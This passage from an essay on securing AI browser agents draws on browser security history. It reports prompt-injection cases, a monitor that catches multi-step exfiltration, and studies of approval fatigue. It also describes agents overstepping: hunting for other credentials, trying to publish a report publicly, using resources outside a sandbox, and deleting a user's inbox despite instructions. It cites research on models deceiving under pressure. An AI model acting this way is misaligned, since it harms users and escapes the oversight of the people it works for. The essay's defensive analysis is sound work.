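Labels that record where data came from could help a little. CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is true, but such labels could show the doctor that the diagnosis depends on an unverified questionnaire, so the doctor would know what to check.

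Labels don't help when the reader intends harm, for example when someone asks for instructions for making a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests and use filters to catch the answers, but both are forms of vetting, and determined people can look for wording that gets through. Containment can still limit who uses the model, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

### Misuse of permissions the user gave

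Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to an imitation of Walmart's online store to order an Apple Watch. Sometimes it entered its stored card number and address and paid within seconds, without asking the user. It had permission to use the card and was on the site where the researchers had told it to shop.

Browsers depend on people for several security checks. They display the address so that a user might notice a wrong name, ask before a page uses the camera, and let a page open a pop-up only after the user has clicked something. When an agent operates the browser, there may be no person watching.

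Software could compare addresses instead. If the user asks for Walmart by name, a rule that allows payments only to Walmart's real domain would stop the purchase. The rule wouldn't help a user who finds a fraudulent shop and tells the agent to buy from it. Iqbal's system, INTACT, doesn't cover that case either, because it guards against third parties on a page and assumes the site's owner is honest.

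A genuine site can also carry hostile text, which cannot send data itself but can lead an agent to do so. Iqbal cites cases in which instructions hidden in Reddit posts and comments led agents to leak users' one-time login codes and card numbers.

The hardest misuse to spot is spread over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

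1. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only".
2. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`.
3. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so checking the third step alone reveals nothing wrong. Someone can detect the violation only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

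Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that makes this connection. It records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own description. Each new file inherits the history of its sources, much as labels pass to new text in SOPGuard. If part of that history is missing, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of treating the file as safe. It detected 89.2% of 120 situations where the next step would have broken the user's rule. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

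But the monitor needs a rule to enforce, and the user who wants a good speaker for under $100 hasn't stated one that excludes bad speakers. In that case, software can only limit the loss. If it caps spending at $100 and allows one order per task, a fake shop or a false review can cost the user at most $100.

### Access makes agents useful

Most web pages need very little from the user's computer. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Pages showed about four prompts per 1,000 page loads for the four most commonly requested permissions (notifications, location, microphone and camera). Browser designers could therefore deny pages nearly all access by default without giving many users reason to complain.

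The drawback of taking access away from an agent is much more obvious. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited, according to a University of Washington article.

The number of possible leaks also grows faster than the number of accounts. Data can move from any account to any other, so an agent connected to *n* accounts has this many routes:

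routes = *n* × (*n* − 1)

Two accounts have two routes, and ten accounts have 90. SOPBench tested exactly this kind of movement between sites.

However, an agent can be useful for many tasks without access to everything during each one. If a task needs only three of the ten accounts, the software can disconnect the other seven until the task is over, which leaves six routes instead of 90. Chrome's origin sets and ceLLMate's permissions both work roughly this way. The approach suits narrow requests, such as buying one speaker, but few people would buy an assistant that could handle only those. It suits "sort out my trip" much less well, because the agent may need the user's mail, calendar, bank card and several travel sites at once.

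### How people respond to browser warnings

When software can't determine whether an action is acceptable, designers often have it prompt the user. Browsers have done this for decades, with mixed results.

Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. Users clicked through between 9% and 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing. For certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a server's identity, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

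The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that a legitimate server was misconfigured. People also paid less attention to warnings they saw often. Google got more people to make the safe choice by redesigning its certificate warning to steer them towards it. So people can respond sensibly to warnings that are rare, accurate and clear.

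In Harbach's data, users allowed 14.6% of permission prompts, denied 8.8%, and ignored or closed the rest. They granted most requests for the camera or microphone, which a page tends to make when someone is starting a call, but at most a fifth of requests to send notifications. Ignoring a prompt is safe, because the page doesn't get the permission and usually keeps working. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Uppal, Paicu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a quieter prompt in Chrome reduced unwanted interruptions and barely changed how often users granted permission.

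An agent's approval prompt is different because the agent can't finish the user's task until the user says yes. Ignoring the prompt is still safe, but the task stays unfinished.

### How people approve agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

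The testers had less to lose than they would have on their own computers, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. But other researchers also found that people approved many actions they should have refused.

| Study | What people judged | Share they let through |
|---|---|---|
| Akhawe and Felt | Browser warnings about malware and phishing | 9–23% |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command during coding work | 86.4% |
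| Yan | Actions beyond the user's request, with a prompt for every action | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Unsafe requests, with an ordinary prompt | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Unsafe requests, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 11 let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Thirty let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, so not every approval was a mistake.

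Yan also tried letting people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of them. Yan recruited some of this group later than the other groups, so the comparison between groups isn't fully random. Still, the rules didn't spare people the decisions they found hard, and this group felt about as much in control as the others did.

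*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had switched approval off or let everything through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

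Better prompts lead people to approve fewer unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different kind of prompt and had them judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The best prompt used the same facts to state the overall consequence, such as that an attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people still approved 24.2%. With groups this small, the last improvement could be due to chance.

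The better prompt also took longer to read, with a median of 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. At 100 prompts a day, that would be 55 minutes instead of 27. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, these volunteers knew that reviewing was their whole job, and a busy programmer is unlikely to stay that attentive.

Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may work better than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, which is sensible if they can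 do so before the damage is done.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a model review each action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The check is still a form of vetting and can miss less obvious dangers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

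### When the model itself is unreliable

Chromium's designers assumed that an attacker could take over the renderer, and they treated it as a black box that takes in HTML and returns a picture of the page. A hijacked renderer can draw a false page, but the rest of the browser doesn't rely on it to judge whether a payment is wise or a file is safe to delete.

An agent's software can likewise distrust the model when it limits access to files and the network. But the user still relies on the model's judgement to choose the speaker, summarise the contract or write the program.

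An agent may also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be too eager to finish the task, make an honest mistake, follow a planted instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic has recorded several examples of overeagerness in its own work. One agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Another couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In tests in 2026, models also sometimes used resources outside the sandbox they were working in.

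Anthropic writes that it doesn't currently see the fourth reason in practice, but other evidence about models' honesty is less reassuring. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, calls deception by AI systems "an empirically demonstrated risk". *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models in matched pairs of situations, one neutral and one with some pressure, incentive or opportunity to deceive. Rates of deception varied a lot with the task and conditions, and a model that rarely deceived in neutral situations could still be prone to it in others. Good behaviour in ordinary testing is therefore weak evidence about behaviour under pressure. These results don't show that a model has a lasting aim of its own, since a test can draw out deception that serves only the task at hand.

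Containment can block a forbidden action whatever its cause. A network rule, for example, stops a forbidden upload whether the model was hijacked, confused or dishonest. But containment does nothing about a bad answer that the user accepts. A model in a perfect sandbox can still write a program with a hidden flaw, and the flaw leaves the sandbox when the user installs the program.

Chrome's treatment of site icons suggests a partial remedy: ask an untrusted component only for results that something else can easily check. Software can verify that a list is in order or that a proposed meeting fits everyone's calendar, without trusting the model that produced it. Software has no comparable way to check whether a contract summary left out an important clause. A second model can review the first one's work, but it adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes.

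### When a failure can't be undone

Browser makers accept some failures. Barth and colleagues estimated that their design would have contained about 70% of the most dangerous known vulnerabilities, and they concluded that this captured most of the benefit of sandboxing. Attackers still exploit several new flaws in Chrome each year. These attacks are tolerable because most of the damage is limited and repairable. A bank can refund a payment, a user can change a password, and Google can patch the flaw before attackers use it against most people.

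Expected harm is a reasonable measure when losses are small and recoverable. It is less useful when one failure could be permanent and very large, because there may be no later successes to offset it. In that case, the chance that such a failure ever happens matters more than the average harm.

In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions. Most would do little harm even if they were wrong. But suppose, as an invented figure, that one irreversible action in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong, and that these failures are independent. Then:

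chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Making the model ten times more reliable would reduce this to about 8%. Removing the agent's access to nine tenths of those actions would have the same effect, and a developer can verify a missing permission far more easily than a failure rate of one in 100,000.

Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Cases like this are the strongest argument for limiting what an agent can do when the stakes are high. An agent without permission to delete could not have done this. If the mail program had let it only move messages to a folder that empties after 30 days, the researcher would have had 30 days to restore them.

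Such limits are more valuable because agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Iqbal's INTACT sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them, so the software can prompt the user only about the ones that matter. For example, a change to the page on the user's screen can be reversed, unlike a request sent to another server. Anthropic's automated check should never approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants one of these has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

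Limits of this kind work only if the designer recognises the irreversible actions in advance, and some look ordinary. Sending an email is routine, but if it gives a stranger a door code, the disclosure can't be undone. Dangerous instructions in a model's answer can't be taken back either. The designer could only remove access to the model, which would also block everyone with a legitimate use.
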